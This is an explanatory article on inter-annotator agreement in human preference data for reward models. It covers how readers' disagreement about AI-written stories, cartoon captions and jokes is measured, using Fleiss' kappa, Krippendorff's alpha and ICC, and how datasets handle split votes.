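# Disagreement between readers of creative writing, and what reward models learn from it

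## How are preferences between texts collected, and how is agreement measured?

Companies that build language models need a way to tell which of the stories, poems and jokes their models write are better. No program can check a story the way it can check a sum, so developers show a person two texts written for the same prompt and ask them to pick one. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any new text a score. They then train the language model to write texts that score highly.

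Preferences between texts are simplest to work with when people agree about what is good, but readers often disagree about creative writing. When two readers compare the same pairs of stories, they sometimes choose the same story only slightly more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness or a passing mood, and would not recur if the same reader judged again a week later. Some may come from stable differences in taste. To learn how large each part is and how it affects a reward model, researchers first need to understand how people record their votes and what the statistics computed from those votes measure, because the statistics are easy to misread.

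### One label, from prompt to trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of its GPT-3 language model. One of the paper's sample prompts asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Suppose the model writes two versions, and an annotator (a person who judges texts for a dataset, whether a paid worker, student, expert or website user) reads both and picks the second. This choice is called a pairwise preference. The roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs for training.

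The dataset stores each choice as a prompt, the preferred story and the rejected one. Usually only one person made the choice. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of cost, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that repeated labels would have helped them find the cases where contractors disagree and no single model is likely to suit them all. Training does not use the annotator's identity. Labels are called pooled when preferences from many annotators go into one training set with no record of who gave which.

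The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer changed so that it outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To get from scores to choices, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one text depends only on the difference between the two scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgements, write it in this form:

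$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each story. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

The training loss measures how badly the scores fit the votes. For each stored choice, take the probability that the scores imply for the choice the annotator really made, take its negative logarithm, and add up the results over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

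$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the story the annotator picked and $y^-$ is the one she didn't. Reducing this sum pushes the score of the picked story up and the score of the other down. If another annotator reads the same two stories and makes the opposite choice, his vote pushes the scores in the opposite direction. This has the same effect as the first annotator changing her mind, because the formula doesn't include who voted.

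In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits the shift. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can move a lot of probability from one response to the other, so an error that looks minor in the reward model may grow at this stage.

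### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two randomly chosen annotators pick the same text. Take ten pairs of stories, each pair judged by the same five readers, with these invented votes:

| Votes for first story | Votes for second story | Number of story pairs | Agreeing couples of readers, per story pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
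| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 of 10 |

Five readers form ten reader pairs. When the votes split 4–1, six of those pairs agree, all among the four readers who voted alike. When the votes split 3–2, four pairs agree, three in the majority and one in the minority. Over all ten story comparisons, 54 of the 100 reader pairs agree, so raw agreement is 54%.

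Two people tossing coins would reach 50%. Fleiss' kappa subtracts this chance agreement and rescales what is left, so that 0 stands for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the raw agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if everyone voted at random, choosing each option as often as the whole group did. It is the sum of the squares of each option's share of the votes. In the table, the first story received 25 of the 50 votes, so $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.54 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.08$. When there are two options and they receive equal numbers of votes, kappa is always twice the raw agreement minus one.

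Some papers instead report the share of votes that side with the majority, which makes agreement look much stronger. For the same table, that share is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Five people cannot split evenly, so there is always a majority, and coin tosses would on average place 69% of the votes with it.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike with Fleiss' kappa, the number of votes can vary from text to text, and the researcher can decide how much each kind of disagreement counts, so that a 1 against a 5 weighs more than a 4 against a 5. When each vote is a choice between two options and every text gets the same number of votes, the two measures differ only by a correction for small samples, which disappears with thousands of votes. Alpha for the table above is 0.098. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, three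 annotators' judgements of emotion gave a kappa of 0.622 and an alpha of 0.625. Cohen's kappa is the equivalent for two annotators. Its weighted form penalises a disagreement more the further apart the two answers are, so it is common where people can answer "slightly better" or "much better".

Where annotators score each text separately, many researchers report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of all the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the texts:

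$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between texts}}{\text{variance between texts} + \text{remaining variance}}$$

The remainder holds everything else: personal likings, slips of attention and, in most versions, the fact that some annotators are harsh and others lenient.

An ICC can describe one annotator or the average of a panel, and the two values can differ widely. Suppose the variance between stories is 1 and the remaining variance is 4. The ICC for a single reader is then 1/5, or 0.20. Averaging ten independent readers leaves the variance between stories at 1 but reduces the remaining variance to 0.4, so the ICC of the average is 1/1.4, or 0.71. This higher value means that another ten readers would produce fairly similar averages, not that any two readers agree. A paper that reports only the panel's ICC can therefore suggest a consensus that no two readers would show. In a dataset with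 one vote per pair, each label has only the reliability of a single reader.

### Why coefficients from different studies do not compare

The way ties are counted can change measured agreement by about twenty percentage points. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, two students to each pair, with "no preference" as a permitted answer. The two students gave the same answer in 59% of cases, or 81% if a "no preference" from either student also counts as agreement. The students' weighted kappa was 0.40. People also differ in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons.

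*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) forbade ties to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Under this rule, people with no preference must choose arbitrarily, which pulls agreement towards 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) allowed ties but left a comparison out of the agreement count whenever either judge was indifferent. This removes many of the hardest cases and tends to raise measured agreement.

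The number of options also matters, because it changes how often people would agree by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in very early work at OpenAI, researchers who chose the best of four texts agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found 73% agreement among researchers choosing between two summaries. If the options were about equally popular, chance agreement would be 25% with four options and 50% with two, so both results come to a chance-corrected coefficient of roughly 0.46.

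The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more when they compare texts than when they rate them. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* agreed more when they compared. Their individual rankings correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when they compared pairs, and at between 0.71 and 0.87 when they gave scores. This was partly because they used the scale so differently. One gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no such advantage among students, whose weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded preferences. When the same student judged the same two replies in both formats, the preference stated directly matched the one implied by the ratings in only 60% of cases, with ties counted as a separate answer. Agreement coefficients from ratings and from comparisons may therefore not measure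 quite the same thing, even when the people and texts are the same.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be close to zero even when annotators agree on almost every item, if nearly all their answers are the same. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users' preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of the items. Kappa was −0.010, because their answers were so uniform that 97.77% agreement was expected by chance. The same thing happens with fiction. In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators whether each of 30 stories was relevant to its prompt. The answer was yes 92% of the time, and kappa was 0.040. This low kappa doesn't show that the annotators were guessing, since there were almost no irrelevant stories on which they could agree.

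The same problem can affect pairwise preferences, even when researchers shuffle the order to keep "first" and "second" balanced, depending on how they code the votes. If every reader, independently and whatever the pair, prefers the human-written story to the machine-written one four times in five, two readers agree in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Coded as "human" or "machine", these votes give a kappa of 0, because the overall shares also predict 68% agreement. Coded as "first" or "second" in shuffled order, the same votes give 0.36. Both figures are correct, but only the higher one includes the readers' general preference for human stories.

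The number of annotators affects some measures of agreement but not others. Raw agreement and kappa compare pairs of annotators, so a larger panel makes them more precise without pushing them up or down. Unanimity becomes less likely as the panel grows. If annotators voted by coin toss, a panel of three would be unanimous 25% of the time and a panel of five about 6% of the time. A unanimity rate or a panel ICC can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the panel.

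Agreement also depends on the texts being compared. People agree much more readily that a good story beats a bad one than on which of two good stories is better. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with one written by a person. A similar gap appears when the same person judges twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten people who repeated their judgements after three days. They chose the same response again in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. That test covers only 75 comparisons, but the direction is what one would expect. The ICC also falls when the stories are nearly equal in quality, because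 the variance between texts shrinks, even if readers are as consistent as before.

Researchers can also manufacture agreement. After the researchers in the summarisation study discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

### Agreement in general assistant data

A low agreement rate for stories is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree about ordinary chatbot output. In the summarisation data of 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that hired labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% among the contractors who produced the training data. A separate group that had not taken the screening test reached 77.3%, so selecting annotators does not automatically raise agreement. The lowest of these early figures comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning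 from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The company had chosen those workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement.

For newer datasets, the published agreement figure is often a weighted kappa, which cannot be converted back into raw agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for a dataset of real user requests with four annotations per pair, and 0.389 for another dataset, HelpSteer2.

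Some papers report much higher values. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, calculated after removing outlying votes and the items with the largest disagreements. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reports kappa before and after such cleaning, and the two values differ greatly.

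| Data | Whose agreement | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Separate labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55* |
| Assistant dialogues, 2022 (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26* |
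| HelpSteer2, 2024 (*Diverging Preferences*) | Annotators with each other | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Annotators, before cleaning | not given | 0.49 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2025 | Annotators, after cleaning | not given | 0.88 (weighted) |

*Calculated from raw agreement on the assumption of two balanced options.*

In the early datasets, two people picked the same response in roughly 63% to 77% of cases. Excluding the cleaned data, most agreement coefficients, old and new, lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The invented table's 54% agreement and coefficient of 0.08 would be far below both ranges.

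### What datasets do with split votes

Many datasets hold only one vote per pair, so they cannot show disagreement. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated judgements, they found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually bought one label per comparison, because the same money then covered more comparisons.

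The simplest way to combine several votes on a pair of texts is to take the majority. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, where at least three experts judged each pair of long research reports written by AI systems. Under majority voting, a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote produce the same training label. In the invented table above, it would turn ten divided or nearly divided panels into ten definite preferences, half of them decided by a single vote. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this deliberately, treating minority votes as noise. Training on every vote still combines them, and under ideal conditions it ranks texts by their Borda scores, the average probability that a text is preferred to a randomly drawn competitor.

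Preferences given on a graded scale can be averaged. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number.

They also dropped comparisons in which even the three closest votes spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the tasks. Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for instance, leave −1, 2 and 3, with a spread of four. They then dropped comparisons whose average vote rounded to zero, another 22% of the samples. These included votes of −1, −1 and 1, which a majority rule would have recorded as a win for the first response. Removing outliers and wide spreads raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing the zero averages raised it to 0.878.

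The argument for dropping items with split votes is that disagreement marks a bad item. For the successor dataset, Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests the task is too subjective or the annotators missed something important. The evidence for this is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues tried several filters, including one that left out the workers with the poorest agreement, and found that filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Dsouza and Kovatchev could raise their weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 by discarding the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement. But the students disagreed on mostly different items when they compared replies than when they rated the same replies one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the items are at fault.

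For stories and poems, subjectivity is a reason to keep the pairs that readers disagree about. If two groups of readers reliably want different things from a story, a spread filter deletes the pairs that divide them most sharply, and the published agreement coefficient describes only the pairs that remain.

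## How much do readers disagree about stories?

Two people comparing short stories by strong language models may agree only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read the same 60 pairs of stories and chose the one they preferred in each pair. On average, two students made the same choice for 51.9% of the pairs. Other studies of fiction report agreement of around 80% or more. The studies used different stories, readers and questions, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

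### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

The researchers wanted to know whether models trained to reason at length before they answer also write better fiction. They collected 20 premises, 15 from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from Reedsy, a platform for authors. In one, a dragon kidnaps a maid instead of a princess and comes home to find its treasure sorted by origin, colour and value. For each premise, they generated three pairs of stories of about 500 words, one story by a reasoning model and the other by a non-reasoning model from the same company. Forty pairs compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with its predecessor GPT-4o, half of them with GPT-5 set to reason for longer. The other 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company built on the same base model.

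The readers were undergraduates in English and psychology at one university. The researchers picked them from 70 applicants for their English, their interest in the project and their experience of reviewing short stories. After a training session, each student had a week to judge all 60 pairs and received $100. The two stories in each pair appeared side by side without the models' names, and the student made six choices between them. Five followed the Psychological Depth Scale, which covers authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. The sixth was an overall preference. The students could not declare a tie.

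Averaged over the six questions, raw agreement was 53.9% and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070. For overall preference, raw agreement was 51.9% and alpha was 0.038. Seven people choosing by coin toss on 60 pairs would agree at least that often about one time in ten, so the result is consistent with the readers having no shared overall preferences. Raw agreement on empathy was 59.2%, well above what chance would produce.

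All seven students preferred the same story in only three of the 60 pairs. If they had chosen at random, about one pair would have been unanimous on average, and three or more would have been unanimous about 7% of the time, so chance could explain this result. The researchers treat the three pairs as evidence that readers converge when one story is clearly better, and the students' comments give this some support. In one pair, they praised the imagery and dialogue in DeepSeek-V3's story and complained that DeepSeek-R1's took too long to reach the premise.

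The students also differed in which kind of model they favoured. The share of pairs in which a student chose the reasoning model's story ranged from 36.7% to 80%, with an average of 55.2%. If a student chose at random, that share would fall between roughly 37% and 63% nineteen times out of twenty, so chance could explain the lowest figure but not the highest. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each of the 18 combinations of question and model pairing. In 12 of them, votes varied more between students than between pairs of stories.

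The students' comments make some of the split votes look reasonable. One vote was 4–3, between two stories about a god with a humble shrine and the woman who had visited it every year since childhood. One student found the first more engaging because it showed the stages of life in a straightforward way. Another chose the second because it went deeper into the god's character and made the worshipper's death more profound. This fits the researchers' finding that the students weighted the five qualities differently in their overall preferences.

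### Were the readers careless?

Agreement near 50% would also result if the students had clicked through without reading. The researchers logged the time each student spent on each pair, and the median ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest student to 418 for the slowest. No student showed signs of rushing toward the end. The fastest student's time is still a concern, because two stories came to about 1,070 words. Reading them in 108 seconds would require a pace of nearly 600 words a minute, and that time also included six decisions.

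The researchers kept this student's votes because the student was an English major and a professional reader, worked at a steady pace, and had little effect on the results. Removing the votes changed the reasoning models' share by no more than 1.9 percentage points on any question, and removing any other student changed it by at most 4.1 points. These small changes show that no single student drove the overall result, but not that everyone was reading. The group's average was already close to 50%, so a student who tossed a coin for every answer would barely have moved it either.

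In a survey after the task, all seven students said they were confident in their judgements, though least so about narrative complexity. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought tiredness would have changed some answers and two answered "maybe".

The best evidence against random clicking comes from comparing each student's answers with one another. For six of the seven students, the overall preference matched the choice on at least one of the five qualities far more often than expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. A student could still produce this pattern by forming a hasty impression and answering all six questions from it. No student judged the same pair twice, so the study doesn't show how many of the votes would stay the same after a second reading.

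The lack of a tie option probably also lowered the agreement figure. Each model contributed only one story per pair, so the result depends partly on which stories the models happened to produce. The readers were seven students from two departments of one university, and a more varied group might disagree even more.

### The same scale on more uneven stories

Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues introduced the Psychological Depth Scale in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024). Five people rated each of 97 stories from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities. The stories came from Reddit writers and 2023 language models, many of them weak, so the stories varied in quality much more than those in the later study. The five-person averages had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.60.

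To compare this with their seven students, the researchers behind *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliable the average of $k$ readers will be from the ICC of a single reader, $r$:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

A single student's empathy ratings had an ICC of 0.19, so the mean of five students' ratings would have an ICC of $5 \times 0.19 / (1 + 4 \times 0.19) = 0.54$. Averaged across the five qualities, the ICC for five students would be 0.27, less than half the 2024 figure.

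| Quality | Raw agreement, 2026 | Alpha, 2026 | ICC of five readers, 2026 | ICC of one reader, 2024 | ICC of five readers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.2% | 0.186 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Emotion provoked | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
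| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 | – | – | – |

The ICC of a single reader was much lower, at 0.24 on average in 2024 and 0.08 in 2026. Individual readers agreed only weakly on the older, more uneven stories, and even less on the newer ones.

Part of this drop probably comes from the format. A score from 1 to 5 records how good a reader thought a story was, whereas a forced choice records only which of two stories the reader preferred. If two readers' impressions are normally distributed and correlate at 0.24, their forced choices will correlate at only $(2/\pi)\arcsin(0.24)$, or about 0.15. By this rough calculation, the change of format alone would account for more than half of the drop. The rest could come from the smaller differences in quality, from the different readers, or from the premise shared by both stories in a pair, since liking the premise could not favor either story.

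### Agreement by criterion

To some extent, readers agree more on certain qualities than on others whatever the stories. In both studies of psychological depth, they agreed most on empathy. But agreement on narrative complexity was ordinary in 2024 and the lowest of any quality in 2026.

The result for complexity is different again in HANNA, an older collection of story ratings, where readers agreed more about complexity than about any other criterion. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the collection, in which three readers scored each story on six criteria. For the three-reader averages, *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) reports ICCs of 0.56 for complexity, 0.48 for relevance to the prompt, 0.46 for engagement, 0.34 for empathy, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise. The Spearman–Brown formula converts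 these to single-reader values of about 0.30 for complexity and 0.11 for surprise, with an average near 0.19 across the six criteria.

Readers agreed most about complexity in 2022 and least about it in 2026. A plausible reason is that the 2026 stories were all similarly complex. Capable models wrote them to nearly the same length, and every model was told to weave intricate relationships and conflicts. When stories differ little in complexity, the agreement coefficient is low even if readers mean the same thing by "complexity".

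Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent figures for other criteria in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*. They gave six fairly small language models the same story assignments both all at once and one requirement at a time over several turns. Three unpaid volunteers rated 100 of the stories from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.232 for craft, 0.213 for effectiveness within the genre, 0.201 for structure and coherence, 0.077 for characterisation and 0.036 for originality. The volunteers gave a story the same mark for originality only 30% of the time, and their marks differed by about a point on average.

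Readers agreed least about novelty in both studies that measured it, HANNA as surprise and this one as originality. This may be because how original a plot seems depends on what else a person has read. With only two studies, another possible explanation is that the stories were about equally unoriginal.

Individual volunteers agreed only weakly, but as a group they usually rated the version written from complete instructions higher for craft. When Singh and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each story, that version scored higher in 34 of the 50 pairs and lower in 10.

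Agreement can be higher when readers describe how a story is built than when they judge how good it is. Liu and colleagues had three people mark the stages of the plot in 200 very short stories, from an initial calm through a disruption to a new calm. The ICC of the three-person average was 0.64 for the number of stages found and 0.67 for whether the events were causally and contextually connected. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence outside fiction in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which studied about 1,200 concepts used to describe texts in eight domains. People agreed moderately or better on 76% of the concepts that language models struggled to convey to one another.

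Readers can disagree even about questions that sound factual. When Liu and colleagues asked whether a story was logical, the ICC was only 0.36. In one story, a man called Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave the story full marks for logic, one of them assuming that Evan still had his everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark, because a man without money can't afford anything. The text supports either reading, since it doesn't mention any other money.

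### Studies in which readers agree

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *Rubric Curriculum RL* than the figures so far show. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write better stories by rewarding it on a growing list of criteria. Three professionals who had engaged with creative writing then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original. Any two of them agreed on which story was better overall in 76.8% to 84.8% of the pairs, and all three agreed in 70.8%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.548.

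The three readers preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. If each had favoured it at that rate independently of the others, any two would have agreed on about 58% of pairs. They actually agreed on about 80%, so beyond their general preference for the trained model, they must also have agreed on which pairs were exceptions.

Some of the highest agreement in any study of stories comes from *STORYTELLER* (2025), which describes a program that plans a plot as a chain of events before writing it out. Native English speakers compared its stories with those of six other systems, with at least two people judging each pair. Cohen's kappa varied a good deal with the opponent:

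| Opponent | Average length of its stories (words) | Share of comparisons that STORYTELLER won | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,076 | 91% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 5,173 | over 80% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1,578 | over 80% | 0.73 |
| LongWriter-glm4-9b | 5,191 | 83% | 0.66 |
| LongWriter-llama3.1-8b | 5,659 | 79% | 0.60 |
| DOC v2 | 7,323 | 82% | 0.59 |

A kappa of 0.85 means that two readers gave the same verdict more than nine times out of ten. But STORYTELLER's stories averaged about 7,600 words, seven times the length of GPT-4o's. Readers may have agreed so often in that comparison because one text was a long story and the other a sketch. Kappa was lower against opponents that wrote longer stories, except for Qwen2-72B, whose stories contained repeated paragraphs. The fairest of the six comparisons is with DOC v2, whose stories were nearly as long as STORYTELLER's.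 Its kappa of 0.59 is still far higher than any in the study of psychological depth.

### Does agreement follow the gap in quality?

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* suggests that these differences arise because most readers agree when one story is much better than the other, but choose by personal taste when the two are close in quality, so their votes split. If that is right, agreement should fall as language models improve and their stories become more alike.

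A simple model shows what the explanation commits one to. Let $d$ be the difference in shared quality between two stories, meaning the part of the judgement that readers have in common. Each reader adds a personal leaning towards one story or the other, and across readers these leanings are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. The chance that a reader picks the better story, and the chance that two readers agree, are then

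$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad \text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no difference in quality, two readers agree half the time. With a difference as large as the spread of personal leanings, they agree in 73% of cases, and with one twice as large in 96%. If every pair in a study had the same gap, the students' 51.9% would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of that spread. The 80% among the professionals who compared the two versions of Qwen3-4B would correspond to about 1.2 times the spread.

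Agreement in this model depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $s$, so similar tastes among readers can raise it as much as a large difference in quality between the stories. The three professionals may have agreed so often because the small model's stories varied widely in quality, or because they had similar ideas of what makes a good story. We can't tell which from the agreement figures alone. Carelessness also increases $s$, which makes the cause of any given figure even harder to identify.

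Several findings suggest that readers agree more when the gap in quality is wider. Stiennon and colleagues found higher agreement when a person had written one of the two summaries than when the same model had written both. The STORYTELLER results broadly fit too, since kappa was highest against the opponent it beat most often, although differences in length would predict much the same pattern. The drop in agreement between the two studies of psychological depth is also consistent with this explanation, but the readers and the format changed along with the stories.

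Other results fit less well. HANNA's readers judged stories from generators dating from 2022 or earlier, yet a single reader's ICC averaged only about 0.19. Singh and colleagues tested small, uneven models, and their volunteers could tell the two versions apart on average, but alpha never rose above 0.232. Poor and uneven stories are evidently not enough to make readers agree. The three model pairings that the students judged show no clear pattern either. GPT-5 with longer reasoning won 62.9% of the overall votes against GPT-4o, with an alpha of 0.050. DeepSeek-R1 came closer to an even split against DeepSeek-V3, winning 42.9%, yet alpha was slightly higher at 0.074. With 20 pairs in each group, though, differences this small mean little.

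The argument is also partly circular. The researchers had no trusted measure of how much the stories in a pair differed in quality. They inferred that the gap was small from the kind of models they compared and from the lack of consensus, then used the small gap to explain the lack of consensus. Their AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, which would suggest a consistent difference in quality if the judge could be trusted.

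The prediction that readers will agree less as models improve is most plausible for pairs of stories written by the same model, which is how developers often collect training data. As a model becomes more reliable, it writes fewer bad stories that readers would agree to reject. But agreement depends on the difference in quality between the two stories, which can stay large however good the better one is. People comparing a new model with one from several years earlier might agree as often as readers do now.

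The most direct test would have the same readers judge both closely matched and very unequal pairs of stories, in random order and all of similar length, after a separate panel had rated the gap in quality within each pair. If agreement stayed near 52% even on the most unequal pairs, the explanation would be wrong. Another test would give readers like the 2026 students a forced choice between stories from the 2024 collection. If they disagreed about those as much as the students did about GPT-5's stories, the improvement in models could not be the cause of the low agreement. The forecast would also fail if varied groups of readers regularly reached 75% or 80% agreement on stories from closely matched strong models.

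## How much do they disagree about poems and jokes?

Two people choosing the funnier of two jokes agree about 54% to 77% of the time, depending on who they are and which jokes they compare. The range for stories is almost the same. Agreement about poems is harder to express this way, because researchers have often asked readers to rate poems one at a time and then compared the average ratings. In an experiment with Czech poetry, readers gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed a machine had written, which suggests that beliefs about who wrote a poem can also cause disagreement.

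### Five experts and a crowd

A study of cartoon captions tests almost directly whether readers agree more when the gap in quality is larger. Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Visitors to a website rate them "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and these votes determine the ranking.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, gave five experts 50 of these cartoons, with two pairs of captions for each. One pair contained the crowd's favourite and the caption it ranked 1,000th, and the other contained the captions ranked 30th and 300th. The experts were cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts who knew the contest well, including its creator, Bob Mankoff. In a sample trial, the choice was between "Unless the apocalypse comes, I'll be back for dinner" and "This was easier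 to carry when it was flat".

Two randomly chosen experts agreed on 77.28% of the pairs with a large quality gap and 67.68% of the pairs with a smaller one. There were only 50 pairs of each kind, and the ten-point difference is roughly twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Because the judges and cartoons were the same in both cases, this is better evidence that a larger quality gap increases agreement than any comparison between separate studies.

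The published values of Fleiss' kappa, 0.36 for the unequal pairs and 0.23 for the closer pairs, look low beside these percentages. If the two options had been equally popular, the same agreement would have given 0.55 and 0.35. The way the researchers coded the votes may explain part of the difference. Recording each vote as "higher-ranked" or "lower-ranked" would give about 0.34 for the unequal pairs and 0.32 for the closer pairs. The second figure is still well above the published value, so the coding can't be the whole explanation.

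The experts also disagreed with the crowd. On average, an expert chose the crowd's favourite in 78% of the unequal pairs and 61.6% of the closer ones. If the experts had sided with the crowd at those rates independently of one another, two experts would have agreed on about 66% of the unequal pairs and 53% of the closer ones. The experts agreed with each other more often than that, particularly on the closer pairs.

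The majority vote also indicates that when the experts disagreed with the crowd, they often did so together. If five people each matched the crowd in 78% of pairs, and their disagreements with it were unrelated, their majority would match it in about 93% of pairs. The experts' majority matched it in 84%. For the closer pairs, the corresponding figures are 71% and 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts may have shared a taste that the voters lacked, or the crowd's ranking may have been unreliable for some captions.

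A language model had to learn this crowd's preferences from its votes. With prompting alone, GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked caption in 67.3% of the unequal pairs and 53.9% of the closer ones. Zhou and colleagues raised its accuracy to 82.4% and 63.2% by training it on 5,580 pairs from other cartoons. Describing the audience to the model helped much less. The best of the nine personas they tried, a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York reading the magazine, produced a net gain of six correct answers in 200. The trained model predicted an average of many people's votes, and even on the unequal pairs, individual experts disagreed with that average about a fifth of the time.

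### When 31.7% agreement is better than chance

Agreement was much lower when people compared jokes by language models. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model to write jokes about news headlines and other prompts, then asked three people to choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. Most pairs compared the new model with a variant of itself or a rival. The jokes could differ a good deal in style. For a headline about Brazil hosting climate talks, one version of the model compared this to asking an arsonist to sell insurance. Another version, trained to reason before answering, wrote that it hoped Brazil could also fix its toaster.

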